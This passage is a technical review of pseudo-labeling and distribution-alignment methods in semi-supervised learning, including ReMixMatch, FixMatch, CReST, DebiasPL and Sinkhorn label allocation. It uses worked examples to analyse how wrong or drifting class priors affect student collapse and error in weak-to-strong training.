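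In SHOT, the classification layer carries information from earlier labels, but training can still match images to the wrong class. Liang and colleagues give the example of an image that scores 0.4 for a wrong class and 0.3 for the correct one, where the confidence term may push the scores to 1 and 0. They added pseudo-labels based on the group of features closest to each image, which raised accuracy by another 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points.

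Suppose a weak-to-strong dataset has 1,000 question-answer pairs, half of them correct. Half are about biology and half about physics, and topic is unrelated to correctness. A student that confidently sorts the pairs by topic has a mutual information of 0.64 and an accuracy of 50%. A student that sorts them by correctness has the same mutual information, and so does one that gets every answer backwards. A skewed prior would expose the backwards student, but not one that sorted by some other property as common as correct answers.

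These students can differ in how often they disagree with the weak labels. If the supervisor gives hard labels, is 70% accurate, and makes equally many mistakes on each topic and in each direction, the correct labeling disagrees with it on 30% of pairs and the topic labeling on 50%. A student that sorts by topic therefore incurs the same loss as one that collapsed to a single class under a fixed threshold, and the same barrier can keep a flexible student from leaving the topic labeling.

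## Distribution alignment in pseudo-labeling

Label regularization and mutual information act on the average prediction by adding a term to the loss. Distribution alignment instead corrects each pseudo-label before the model trains on it. If the model has been predicting a class too often, the correction scales down every new prediction for that class. Researchers developed this method and its variants for semi-supervised learning, where only a few examples have labels, and tested them mostly on images.

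### Rescaling by a running average

Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *ReMixMatch*, introduced distribution alignment as part of a larger training method. They wanted the "fair" spread of predictions that Bridle and colleagues had described, but without a new loss term and without assuming equal classes. For each unlabeled image, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the model's prediction q on a lightly altered copy of the image.
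2. Multiply the probability of each class by p(y)/p̃(y), where p(y) is the class prior and p̃(y) is the model's average prediction on unlabeled images over the last 128 batches.
3. Divide the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Sharpen the result by squaring each probability and dividing by the sum again.
5. Train the model to predict this label for heavily distorted copies of the same image.

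Steps 2 and 3 are distribution alignment:

q̃ = Normalize(q × p(y)/p̃(y))

Berthelot and colleagues estimate the class distribution p(y) from the labeled examples. Suppose the classes are equally common, but the model's predicted probability for class 1 has averaged 0.8.

| | Class 1 | Class 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Running average | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ratio | 0.625 | 2.5 |
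| New prediction | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Prediction × ratio | 0.4375 | 0.75 |
| After renormalizing | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| After sharpening | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The model predicted class 1 with probability 0.7, but this is below its average for that class, so alignment produces a pseudo-label that favors class 0.

### A moved threshold

With two classes, alignment is equivalent to moving the decision threshold. Let q be the predicted probability of class 1, π its prior and a its running average. The pseudo-label favors class 1 when

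q·π/a > (1 − q)·(1 − π)/(1 − a)

If π is 0.5, this simplifies to q > a, so the threshold in the example is 0.8. If π were 0.9 with the same running average, the threshold would be 0.31, because the model would be predicting class 1 too rarely.

ReMixMatch applies the class mass normalization of Zhu and colleagues throughout training, whereas they applied it once, to finished predictions. The rule adds the same constant to every prediction's logit (−1.39 in the example), so, like the median threshold, it keeps the model's ranking of the examples and can't correct a wrong one.

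Unlike a median threshold, alignment doesn't guarantee the target proportions. If 70 of 100 predictions are 0.95 and the other 30 are 0.45, the threshold is their average, 0.8, and 70 examples still go to class 1. Alignment changes 0.95 to 0.83 and 0.45 to 0.17, so the soft labels average 0.63 rather than 0.5.

Alignment may barely correct a student's skewed predictions if they are confident. Suppose two classes are equally common, but the student gives one of them a probability of 0.99 on 90% of inputs and 0.01 on the rest, for an average of 0.892. Alignment lowers the 0.99 to 0.92, but sharpening then raises it to 0.993, so the student gets back roughly the labels it started with.

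Alignment does better against a complete collapse. If a student predicts 0.99 for every input, its running average is also 0.99, and every aligned label equals the prior of 0.5. Nearly tied predictions also get labels close to 0.5. With an average of 0.99, predictions of 0.988 and 0.992 become 0.45 and 0.56 before sharpening, whereas a median threshold between them would make them 0 and 1. Alignment therefore amplifies an arbitrary ranking more slowly than the threshold does.

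### Evidence for alignment

Berthelot and colleagues removed one component of ReMixMatch at a time and measured the error on CIFAR-10, a balanced set of small photographs in ten classes, with 250 labeled images. Removing alignment raised the error rate from 5.94% to 7.28%. Other components mattered more, and removing the heavy distortions raised the error rate to 12.51%. Each figure comes from a single choice of labeled images. In a separate measurement, alignment kept the average prediction much closer to the true class proportions throughout training.

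Alignment did not always prevent collapse. With only 40 labeled images, Berthelot and colleagues found that preventing it also required an auxiliary task in which the model predicts how far an image has been rotated. They don't say whether the collapsed models predicted a single class.

In *Sinkhorn Label Allocation*, Tai, Bailis and Valiant (2021) ran a second test by adding alignment to FixMatch, a method that discards pseudo-labels whose top probability is below a fixed cutoff, usually 0.95. With four labeled CIFAR-10 images per class, alignment lowered the average error over five trials from 9.9% to 5.7%. In both experiments the labeled images had exactly the right class proportions, which is the most favorable case for alignment.

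Alignment may also leave some skew that other methods can remove. In *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning*, Akiba, Matsuo and colleagues (2026) added a penalty on each batch's average prediction to both ReMixMatch, which already includes alignment, and FixMatch. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class is ten times the size of its smallest, the penalty raised ReMixMatch's accuracy from 85.5% to 88.1% and FixMatch's from 80.8% to 81.9%.

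Akiba and colleagues use the cross-entropy between the class prior and the batch average as a penalty, which differs from Mann and McCallum's label regularization only by a constant. They also tried drawing a random target for each batch to imitate chance variation in its composition. Because the penalty is linear in the target, random targets give the same average gradient as the fixed prior for any given model, but add noise. Akiba and colleagues used batches of 448 unlabeled images and warn that smaller batches may reduce the benefit.

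### Why confidence filters favor some classes

A confidence filter like FixMatch's can skew the class distribution even if every pseudo-label it accepts is correct. Suppose a batch has 90 examples from a common class and 10 from a rare one, and the model's confidence exceeds the threshold for 80% of the common examples but only 20% of the rare ones. The filter accepts 72 common examples and two rare ones, so the rare class falls from 10% of the data to under 3% of the pseudo-labels. With batches of 32 and the same rates, about half of the batches would contain no accepted rare examples.

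*CoVar* (Liu, He and Liu, 2026) analyzes this problem at the level of the mini-batch. It argues that judging each prediction separately inherits a bias towards majority classes, because a mini-batch mixes classes that differ in size and in how confident the model is about them. It approximates the average loss over a batch by three terms. The first, which is the only one a confidence filter takes into account, rewards high confidence. The second penalizes uneven probabilities among the classes other than the top choice. The third penalizes batches in which the most confident predictions are also the most uneven in this sense.

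The predictions (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.90, 0.10, 0.00) are equally confident, but the second has a clear runner-up. CoVar treats the second as less reliable, and its penalty for a clear runner-up gets steeper as confidence rises.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on a task where a model assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph and is scored by how well its predicted regions overlap the true ones. Training on confident pixels that also passed their test gave a score of 78.9%. Adding confident pixels that failed the test lowered the score to 77.2%, while adding less confident pixels that passed raised it to 79.8%. Their plots also show more even coverage of common and rare classes than with a fixed cutoff. But the method doesn't set class proportions, and they caution that it depends on what each batch contains, especially when reliable examples of rare classes are scarce.

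In a two-class task, CoVar depends on confidence alone. There is only one class besides the top choice, so its measure of unevenness across the other classes is always zero. CoVar therefore adds nothing to confidence in the yes-or-no tasks of the weak-to-strong experiments.

Confidence filters can produce a skew on balanced data too. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text, on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs split roughly evenly among 1,000 classes. CLIP assigned more than 3,500 photographs to one class, about three times the true number. A stricter filter made the imbalance worse, and at a cutoff of 0.95, more than 60 classes had no accepted predictions. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the skew to classes that look alike, such as ships and planes, since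 FixMatch often labels ships as planes.

### Separate cutoffs and weights for each class

*FlexMatch* (2021) lowers the confidence cutoff for classes with few confident predictions, treating a low count as a sign that the class is hard to learn. In the simplest version, the cutoff for a class is the usual 0.95 multiplied by its count and divided by the largest count. If the leading class has 800 confident predictions and another has 400, the second gets a cutoff of 0.475. FreeMatch, a later method, also adapts its cutoffs during training.

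In the results that Liu and colleagues compiled for CIFAR-10 with four labels per class, FixMatch had an error rate of 8.27%, FlexMatch 5.14% and FreeMatch 4.90%. FixMatch did best of the three on SVHN, a set of house-number digits with unequal classes. With 25 labels per class, its error rate was 2.08%, compared with 4.14% for FreeMatch and 4.95% for FlexMatch. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) points out that FlexMatch assumes balanced classes, which is one possible reason for the difference. If a class is rare, a low count doesn't mean the model has learned it badly.

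Separate cutoffs for each class can slow a growing skew, but they can't reverse a complete collapse, because they only decide which pseudo-labels are used for training and don't change their classes. If a two-class student predicts class 1 for every input, even a cutoff of zero for class 0 yields no examples of class 0.

Weighting the rare class has the same limitation, because a weight can only amplify the rare-class predictions that the model already makes. *RBMatch* (2026) uses weighting to find buildings in overhead images, where each pixel is either building or background. It multiplies the weight of building pixels by the odds of "building" in the labeled data divided by the odds in a running average of recent pseudo-labels. If buildings make up 20% of labeled pixels but 10% of pseudo-labels, each building pixel counts 2.25 times as much. A cap of 3 keeps a temporary error in the running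 average from causing an extreme correction. Distribution alignment instead multiplies the odds of each prediction by the same kind of ratio, so it can turn a background pixel into a building pixel.

### Changing what alignment aims for

On imbalanced data, alignment to the true class proportions still leaves rare classes with few pseudo-labels. *CReST* (Wei, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) therefore aligns to a flatter distribution. It raises each class's proportion to a power t between 0 and 1, then renormalizes. Setting t = 1 gives ordinary alignment, and t = 0 makes the target proportions equal. With t = 0.5, class proportions of (0.9, 0.1) become a target of (0.75, 0.25).

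The full method, CReST+, trains in several rounds and lowers t from 1 to 0.5 over those rounds. After each round, it adds some pseudo-labeled images to the labeled set. With the settings used for FixMatch, it adds every image predicted to be in the rarest class but only about 22% of those predicted to be in the most common class. This takes advantage of a pattern in FixMatch's mistakes. FixMatch found only 8.4% of test images from the rarest class, but nearly all of its predictions of that class were right.

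Wei and colleagues compared the methods on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest, with 10% of the images labeled.

| Method | Accuracy on a balanced test set |
| --- | --- |
| FixMatch | 67.3% |
| FixMatch with ordinary alignment | 69.7% |
| FixMatch with alignment at t = 0.5 | 73.6% |
| FixMatch with CReST+ | 78.1% |

The balanced test set favors methods that predict rare classes more often. In one run, CReST+ raised average accuracy per class on the imbalanced unlabeled images from 67.4% to 81.4%. Accuracy on the rarest class rose from 22.2% to 75.6%, while accuracy on the most common class fell from 98.5% to 92.2%. Weighting these results by class size gives a drop in overall accuracy from about 92% to 89%. A flatter target distribution helps when every class matters equally, but it can increase the total number of mistakes.

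Wang and colleagues' method, DebiasPL, doesn't take a class prior at all. It keeps a running average p̂ of the model's predictions and subtracts part of its logarithm from the logits f:

f̃ = f − λ·log p̂

The pseudo-label comes from the adjusted logits. During training, a further adjustment requires the network to produce larger raw scores for the classes it predicts too rarely.

If λ is 1, the subtraction is the same as distribution alignment with equal classes. DebiasPL therefore needs no prior as an input, but it still pushes pseudo-labels toward an even split. Its default λ of 0.5 applies half of the correction. In the worked example, with a running average of 0.8, the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.67, compared with 0.8 under the full correction, so the prediction of 0.7 stays in class 1. The half correction can fail to reverse a collapse. If every prediction is 0.99, the adjusted predictions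 are 0.91, so every pseudo-label is still 1. With FixMatch's cutoff of 0.95, these examples would drop out of training because 0.91 is below the cutoff.

On balanced CIFAR-10 with four labels per class, the subtraction raised FixMatch's accuracy from 86.1% to 93.3%, and the training adjustment raised it to 94.6%. *DeCrisisMB* (2023), a study of methods for classifying tweets about disasters, applies the subtraction to text.

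All of these methods use one correction per class, regardless of which inputs the model misclassifies. *Class-Specific Distribution Alignment for Semi-Supervised Medical Image Classification* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes the correction depend on the predicted class. For images that the model assigns to class i, the method compares the model's average prediction with its average prediction on labeled images of class i. For example, if the average prediction for unlabeled images classified as moles differs from the average for labeled moles, the method corrects the predictions for those unlabeled images without applying the same ratios to images classified as melanomas.

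They tested the method on photographs of seven skin conditions, where ordinary moles make up about two thirds of the images. With 800 labeled images, accuracy averaged across classes was 41.9% for a model trained only on the labeled images and 39.0% with ordinary alignment. Their full method also includes a queue that balances the unlabeled images. Accuracy was 42.7% with the queue alone and 48.2% with class-specific alignment added. The method needs labeled examples of every class, and its estimates for a class become unreliable once the model rarely predicts it.

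### Assigning labels under class totals

None of these corrections controls exactly how many examples each class receives. Tai and colleagues do this by choosing all the pseudo-labels together. Their method minimizes the sum, over all examples, of −log of the probability that the model gives to the assigned class, while keeping each class below a maximum share of the examples. This is an optimal transport problem, in which the examples are like goods to be shipped and the classes are like warehouses with limited space.

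With two classes and fixed class totals, the solution is a class-balanced threshold on the logit. Moving an example from class 0 to class 1 changes the objective by minus its logit, so assigning the examples with the highest logits to class 1 minimizes the objective. If each class must receive half of the examples, the threshold is the median logit of the whole dataset. Optimal transport extends this rule to any number of classes, where a single ranking of the examples no longer determines the assignment.

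The Sinkhorn algorithm finds an approximate solution by scaling each class's column of probabilities towards its target total, then scaling each example's row to add up to 1, and repeating. One round of this is distribution alignment. In the earlier example of 70 predictions of 0.95 and 30 of 0.45, one round lowers the average from 0.8 to 0.63, and further rounds would bring it to 0.5. Before scaling, Tai and colleagues raise the probabilities to the 100th power, which makes most of the resulting labels close to 0 or 1.

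The method also starts with few pseudo-labels and adds more during training, beginning with those the model is most confident about. On CIFAR-10 with four labeled examples per class, the error rate was 9.7% without class limits and 5.2% with them. The method took about 21% longer to train than FixMatch.

Tai and colleagues set a maximum share of examples for each class. These limits fix the exact class shares only when they add up to 100% and every example receives a label. Otherwise, they may not prevent a skew. For example, if each class is limited to 50% of the examples and only half have been labeled so far, every label could belong to class 1. They observed classes with no labels when the limits were loose or only part of the data had labels, and they suggest adding minimums.

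Maximums are used because the assumed proportions may be wrong. When Tai and colleagues drew the 40 labeled images at random, so that the classes were unevenly represented, the error rate was 18.6% for FixMatch with alignment, 15.0% for their method and 11.2% for plain FixMatch. Maximums reduced the damage from wrong proportions but did not remove it. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) notes a similar weakness in logit corrections based on estimated proportions.

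### Replacing the median threshold

The methods differ in how firmly they control the class shares, and over how many predictions.

| Method | What it fixes or adjusts | Window | Classes | Prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median threshold | Exact share of hard labels | One batch | Two | Even split |
| Distribution alignment | One ratio per class | Last 128 batches | Any number | Proportions in labeled data |
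| Class-specific alignment | A set of ratios for each predicted class | Running average | Any number | Labeled examples of each class |
| *FlexMatch* | Confidence cutoff per class | All unlabeled data | Any number | Assumes equal classes |
| CReST+ | Flattened target, and share of images added | Running average, then a whole round | Any number | Proportions in labeled data |
| DebiasPL | Amount subtracted from each logit | Running average | Any number | None supplied, but favors equal classes |
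| Sinkhorn label allocation | Maximum share per class | Whole dataset | Any number | Known or estimated maximums |

For weak-to-strong training with two balanced classes, the simplest replacement is to harden predictions at their running average instead of the batch median. This doesn't require sorting or holding a full batch in memory, and it can handle batches that are uneven by chance. In the earlier batch with 20 examples from class 1, where the median mislabels four, the new threshold labels all 32 correctly if the student ranks them perfectly, is confident, and has a running average close to 0.5. However, the guarantee is weaker than the median's, because a confident student whose predictions are skewed 90–10 would stay skewed.

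Training on the aligned probabilities, without hardening or sharpening them, would also soften the labels of nearly tied predictions. But it would push the student less strongly toward the confident predictions that the original loss rewards.

Sinkhorn assignment would keep the guarantee and reduce the errors caused by chance variation. On a balanced dataset of 10,000 examples, a threshold at the overall median makes no such errors if the ranking is perfect. But the method relies on stored predictions, which go out of date. Tai and colleagues update an example's prediction only when it appears in a batch, which happens many times in their long training runs. Burns and colleagues trained for two passes, so most stored predictions would come from a much earlier version of the student. A rolling median over the last few hundred predictions would be a compromise. EleutherAI already uses one over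 32 predictions.

Separate confidence cutoffs for each class are a poor substitute for distribution alignment because they can't move an example to the other class. DebiasPL at its default strength is also a weak safeguard because it doesn't change the hard labels of a fully collapsed student. Methods that take their prior from labeled data would need another source, because the student has only weak labels.

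The papers that introduced distribution alignment, CReST, DebiasPL and Sinkhorn label allocation tested them on images, not on strong language models with weak supervisors. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) applies a form of alignment to radar images with partly wrong labels. Its method discards the suspect labels and replaces them with the model's guesses, which tend to concentrate in certain classes unless corrected.

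In the closest experiment to weak-to-strong training, Wang and colleagues used CLIP instead of people to supply the labels. CLIP labeled the ImageNet photographs it was at least 95% confident about, and a separate image model trained on those labels and on its own pseudo-labels for the rest. CLIP's accuracy was 59.6%. The student reached only 55.7% with FixMatch, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the student amplifying CLIP's skew, but 68.3% with DebiasPL. However, unlike in weak-to-strong training, the student was not more capable than its supervisor. The task also had 1,000 classes, so a skewed student could still classify many images correctly, whereas the same kind of skew could end in complete collapse with two classes.

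## When the assumed class proportions are wrong

Class-balanced thresholds, constraints on the average prediction and distribution alignment all pull a student towards class proportions that someone has to supply or assume. If those proportions are wrong, these methods cause errors even in a student that ranks every example perfectly.

### The minimum share of wrong labels

Suppose a share π of n examples is positive (class 1), and a method gives a positive pseudo-label to a share q. Let FP be the number of negatives it labels positive and FN the number of positives it labels negative. Each false positive adds one positive label to the true count and each false negative removes one, so

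qn = πn + FP − FN

and therefore FP − FN = (q − π)n. The total number of errors, FP + FN, is at least as large as the difference between its two parts. So at least a share |q − π| of the labels is wrong.

The proof does not depend on the ranking. A perfect ranking achieves the minimum error rate because it produces only one kind of error. A worse ranking adds false positives and false negatives in equal numbers. With more than two classes, the minimum is half the sum of the absolute differences between the assumed and true shares.

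Burns and colleagues' balancing of their datasets kept this minimum at or below 5% in their main experiments.

### A batch with 10% positives

If 10% of examples are positive, a batch of 32 contains 3.2 positives on average. The median threshold labels 16 examples positive. Even if the true positives all rank at the top, about 13 of the 16 positive pseudo-labels are false, which is 40% of the batch.

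Larger batches reduce the error from chance variation in a batch's composition, but not this error. It also doesn't average out over repeated passes, because most of the mislabeled negatives rank well above the median and get the same wrong label nearly every time.

The weak label can soften the error but often can't reverse it. These are the targets for a false positive:

| Weak label | Target at α = 0.75 | Target at α = 0.5 |
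| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.775 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.65 |

At α = 0.75, the target favors the wrong class even when the supervisor is certain and correct. Suppose the supervisor's labels are all hard and correct. A flexible student fits its targets by predicting 1 for true positives, 0.75 for false positives and 0 for the rest. These predictions keep the same examples above the median, so the targets don't change in the next round. With a test threshold of 0.5, the student is 60% accurate.

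At α = 0.5, the targets for the false positives are at or slightly above 0.5. The student's predictions therefore end up near 0.5 on 40% of the dataset, where small fitting errors determine the predicted class. With a weak label of 0.1, the target is on the correct side of 0.5 only if α is below about 0.44.

### Four combinations of data and prior

The table gives the error rate for a student that ranks examples perfectly, when a threshold enforces the assumed class share in every batch of 32.

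| Case | True share of positives | Assumed share | Prevents collapse? | Wrong pseudo-labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced data, balanced targets | 50% | 50% | Yes | 7% |
| Skewed data, correct prior | 10% | 10% | Yes, but more weakly | 4% |
| Skewed data, equal classes assumed | 10% | 50% | Yes | 40% |
| Drifting proportions, fixed prior | 90% and 10% in alternate batches | 50% | Yes | 40% |

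With balanced data, the threshold prevents collapse and the only unavoidable errors come from chance variation.

A correct prior on skewed data also keeps errors low, but it weakens the penalty for collapsing to the common class. If a student predicts 0.01 for every input, its confidence loss is 2.31 when half the pseudo-labels are positive and 0.47 when 10% are. For very rare classes, the protection can disappear. If 1% of examples are positive, the correct quota of positives for a batch of 32 is 0.32, which rounds to zero. Every pseudo-label is then negative, and the confidence term no longer counteracts collapse. The quota would have to cover hundreds of examples to work.

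Assuming equal classes on skewed data prevents collapse but causes errors, and it can reduce accuracy more than collapse would. Here, where 90% of examples are negative, a student that collapsed to the negative class would be 90% accurate, while the balanced student is 60% accurate. Burns and colleagues' negative results on highly imbalanced data are consistent with this, although they reported them for simpler confidence losses.

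Drift can cause the same errors even if the prior is right overall. In the table's last case, exactly half of all examples are positive, but almost no single batch is balanced. Setting one threshold over many batches would remove these errors, as long as the student's scores are comparable between batches. It would not help with a permanent change in the proportion of positives, say from 50% to 10%, until someone updated the prior. Shuffling the data fixes uneven batches when the whole dataset is available before training, but this isn't possible for a model that adapts to data as it arrives.

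### When predicting almost one class is correct

In some tasks, nearly every input has the same correct answer. Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 messages for rule violations and 100 of them contain one. The table compares three invented classifiers. Recall is the share of violations that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Classifier | Messages flagged | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
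| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never flags anything | 0 | 99.0% | 0% | Undefined | 50.0% |
| Imperfect but useful | 200 | 98.6% | 80% | 40% | 89.4% |
| Perfect ranking, split at the median | 5,000 | 51.0% | 100% | 2% | 75.3% |

The useless classifier has the highest accuracy because the 9,900 harmless messages dominate the score. Its balanced accuracy is low, but the third classifier's is still fairly high even though it raises 4,900 false alarms. Those false alarms lower the third classifier's precision, but its ROC-AUC would still be 100%. For rare classes, recall and precision together are therefore more informative than any one of these scores.

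Another useful metric is the geometric mean of the accuracy on each class. It is zero if a model gets every example of one class wrong, however well it does on the others.

The median threshold also penalizes correct predictions. A student that correctly gives 1% of messages a probability of 0.99 and the rest 0.01 has an average confidence loss of 2.26, almost as high as the 2.31 for a student that has collapsed to a single class.

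When a model keeps training as data arrive, accuracy accumulated during adaptation can hide a late collapse, because correct predictions from before the collapse still count towards the total. Nielen and colleagues therefore evaluated medical classifiers on held-out data after adaptation.

### Deliberately wrong priors

Mann and McCallum tested how much error in the prior their label regularization could tolerate. The task was to classify words in news text as parts of names or as ordinary words, with nine classes and one, five or ten labeled examples per class. One class made up 84% of the data. They added the same number ν to every class's true count before calculating the prior, so increasing ν moves the prior towards equal proportions.

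| Added to each count | Stated share of the largest class | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 84% | – |
| 1,000 | 80% | Almost none |
| 10,000 | 61% | Slight loss |
| 10,000,000 | 11% | Had stopped changing |

Label regularization can tolerate an assumed proportion of 61% because it constrains the average probability, and a model can meet a wrong average by becoming less confident. If the model gave the largest class a probability of about 0.73 on the examples that belong to it and zero on the rest, the average would be 0.61 and its top choice would still be right every time. Hard labels in those proportions, by contrast, would have to be wrong at least 23% of the time.

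A model can also meet a wrong target without making mistakes when there are only two classes. If 10% of examples are positive and the required average is 0.5, a model can predict 1 for the positives and 0.44 for the negatives and still classify every example correctly at a threshold of 0.5. Neither a confidence loss, which penalizes predictions of 0.44, nor a class-balanced threshold allows this. Mann and McCallum's result is therefore encouraging for soft constraints used alone, but it provides little evidence about how much error in the assumed proportions the weak-to-strong method could tolerate.

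The test also covers only one direction of error, because the noise always understated the largest class and never changed the classes' order from most to least common.

### Labeled and unlabeled data with different proportions

Distribution alignment usually takes its class prior from the labeled data, so the prior is wrong when the unlabeled data have different class proportions. Kim, Hur and colleagues (2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning*. Their largest labeled class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, and they varied the class proportions in the unlabeled set.

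The last column of the table gives the earlier bound for these ten-class proportions, which is the minimum share of pseudo-labels that would be wrong if alignment matched the labeled proportions exactly. The other columns give balanced accuracy.

| Unlabeled classes | FixMatch, no alignment | ReMixMatch, labeled proportions | ReMixMatch, estimated proportions | Minimum wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
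| Same order, largest 50 times the smallest | 73.9% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 6% |
| Equal | 68.9% | 48.3% | 85.0% | 49% |
| Reverse order, largest 100 times the smallest | 65.5% | 49.0% | 75.3% | 86% |

With badly wrong proportions, ReMixMatch scored about 10 percentage points below the 58.8% of a model trained only on the labeled images, so the unlabeled images did more harm than good. The two ReMixMatch columns differ only in the target proportions for alignment, which is strong evidence that the wrong prior caused the loss. When the unlabeled classes were equal, the geometric mean was 19.5% with the labeled proportions and 84.3% with the estimated ones. The low geometric mean indicates that the model hardly ever recognized some classes, which isn't apparent from the balanced accuracy of 48.3%.

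Accuracy in the reversed case is much higher than one might expect from a minimum error of 86%, because alignment doesn't match its target exactly and the model also trains on several thousand correct labels.

Dropping the prior isn't a safe alternative. In the same experiments, MixMatch, which doesn't use alignment, produced pseudo-labels with a 1,046-to-1 imbalance when the imbalance in both sets was 150 to 1. At 100 to 1, it had better balanced accuracy than training on the labeled images alone (64.8% against 58.8%) but a slightly worse geometric mean (49.0% against 51.0%). Kim and colleagues then made the smallest changes to its pseudo-labels that would match their totals to the correct proportions, which raised the two scores to 67.9% and 61.2%.

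Other methods favor equal classes without taking a prior as an input. According to *Beyond Distribution Estimation* (Hou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), FreeMatch does this and therefore produces many false pseudo-labels for rare classes when the data is skewed. The paper compares methods on CIFAR-10 with four labeled images per class. The unlabeled classes were equal, steadily decreasing in size ("long-tailed"), or unequal in an arbitrary order. The figures below are averages over three sizes of unlabeled set, with imbalances of 50, 100 and 150 to 1 in the skewed versions.

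| Method | Equal | Long-tailed | Arbitrary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on true labels for all images | 90.8% | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| FixMatch | 59.5% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| FreeMatch | 71.4% | 48.3% | 51.2% |
| SAGE | 78.5% | 63.3% | 65.6% |

Some of the decline occurs because skewed data contain fewer images of the rare classes, not because the prior is wrong. Even a model trained on true labels lost 11 points between equal and long-tailed data. FixMatch lost about 12, while FreeMatch lost 23. FreeMatch's preference for equal classes seems to have given it a 12-point lead over FixMatch on equal data but no lead on long-tailed data, where the preference was wrong. FreeMatch wasn't clearly worse than FixMatch there, though, and individual results varied by several points between runs.

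Hou and colleagues' method, SAGE, tries to avoid relying on class proportions. It compares each image's features with a fixed set of evenly spaced reference directions, links images with similar patterns, and trains the network to keep linked images close together. The classifier used for testing learns only from the labeled images, while a second classifier, discarded after training, learns from the pseudo-labels. SAGE still lost 15 points on long-tailed data, but it had the highest accuracy of any semi-supervised method in every CIFAR-10 setting.

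Another response is to choose among a few preset priors. *Keep It on a Leash* (2025) objects that earlier methods assume the unlabeled class proportions are equal, long-tailed or reverse long-tailed, when real data may follow none of these patterns. Its method adapts to arbitrary proportions, but with four labels per class it averaged 55.0% across Hou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, below FreeMatch's 56.9%.

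### Data that arrive in class order

In test-time adaptation, class proportions can change from one batch to the next. A car's camera records mostly other cars on a highway and more pedestrians in a city. Without balancing, these changes can cause collapse. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two classes of points, red and green. The first two batches contain only red points, and entropy minimization moves the decision boundary away from them to make the predictions more confident. When green points arrive in the third batch, the boundary has already moved past them, so the model classifies them as red.

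In a test on images grouped by class, the model collapsed at two of three learning rates, and the entropy curves could not be used to tell which two. Choosing settings in advance didn't solve the problem. Boudiaf and colleagues tuned Tent for each of 12 scenarios and then applied those settings to the others. In the worst case, the adapted model scored 66 percentage points lower than the unadapted one. They saw the same trend in the other parameter-updating methods they tried.

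*Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) tracked a model trained on each incoming batch while the class proportions kept changing. The model predicted fewer and fewer classes until only one remained. A model trained on random batches from a stored, balanced set of examples stayed stable.

*NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) builds such a set, a memory of 64 examples, from the model's own predictions. Once the memory is full, a new example replaces a random one from the class with the most stored examples. If the new example belongs to that class, it may replace another example of the same class, with a probability that keeps the stored examples spread over time. The model trains on the memory after every 64 new examples.

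Like inverse-frequency weighting, this kind of balancing leaves the labels alone. It changes only which examples the model trains on. The |q − π| bound doesn't force any errors, because the method never has to label a negative example positive to fill a quota. If the predictions are mostly right, the memory really is balanced, and the assumption of equal classes holds for the training data. But a model that has already collapsed would fill the memory with examples of a single predicted class, so the method can't reverse a collapse.

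On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the unadapted model's error rate was 42.3%. Tent's was 18.8% with shuffled data and 76.4% when images of the same class tended to arrive together. *NOTE* had error rates of 20.1% and 21.1% in the same two conditions. On frames from a driving dataset with simulated rain, shown in their natural order, Tent raised the error rate from 12.3% to 39.6%, while *NOTE* lowered it to 10.9%.

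Most of Tent's failure on the class-ordered images came from batch normalization rather than entropy minimization. Replacing the network's normalization statistics with those of each batch, without any training, already gave an error rate of 73.4%.

Balancing the memory by class also mattered less than spreading it over time. Gong and colleagues compared their memory with one that samples evenly over time but ignores the predicted class, using their modified normalization with both. On the class-ordered streams, the error rate was 21.1% with the balanced memory and 20.5% with the time-only memory on CIFAR-10 images, and 47.0% and 48.2% respectively on a version with 100 classes. Every class appeared equally often in those streams overall, so random sampling over time was already nearly balanced. Balancing by class should matter more when some classes are rare throughout.

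*Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) trains a small extra network that uses an estimate of the current class proportions to adjust part of the main model. Boudiaf and colleagues instead leave the model's parameters fixed and correct only its outputs, so that similar inputs in a batch get similar predictions. Because nothing carries over between batches, errors can't accumulate. In Gong and colleagues' tests, this method reduced the error rate from 42.3% to 36.2% on the class-ordered CIFAR-10 images but raised it to 44.1% on shuffled ones.

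### Mismatched groups in weak-to-strong training

Proportions can also differ in ways that class balancing doesn't address. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied groups within the data in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, the task is to classify photographs as showing water birds or land birds. Most birds appear against their usual background, but a minority group appears against the other one. A model can do well on the majority by using the background instead of the bird.

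Their analysis has two proportions, the minority group's share of the data that trained the supervisor (η_ℓ) and its share of the data that the supervisor labels for the student (η_u). They derive the errors of both models for a simplified regression problem. If the student and supervisor represent the groups in very different ways, the part of the student's error caused by the groups is proportional to

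(η_u − η_ℓ)²

The student outperforms its supervisor, given enough unlabeled data, when the minority group's share is the same in the supervisor's data and the student's. If the shares differ, the student may not outperform the supervisor no matter how much unlabeled data it gets. This can happen, for example, when the minority share is 40% in the supervisor's data and 10% in the student's, and the groups are far enough apart.

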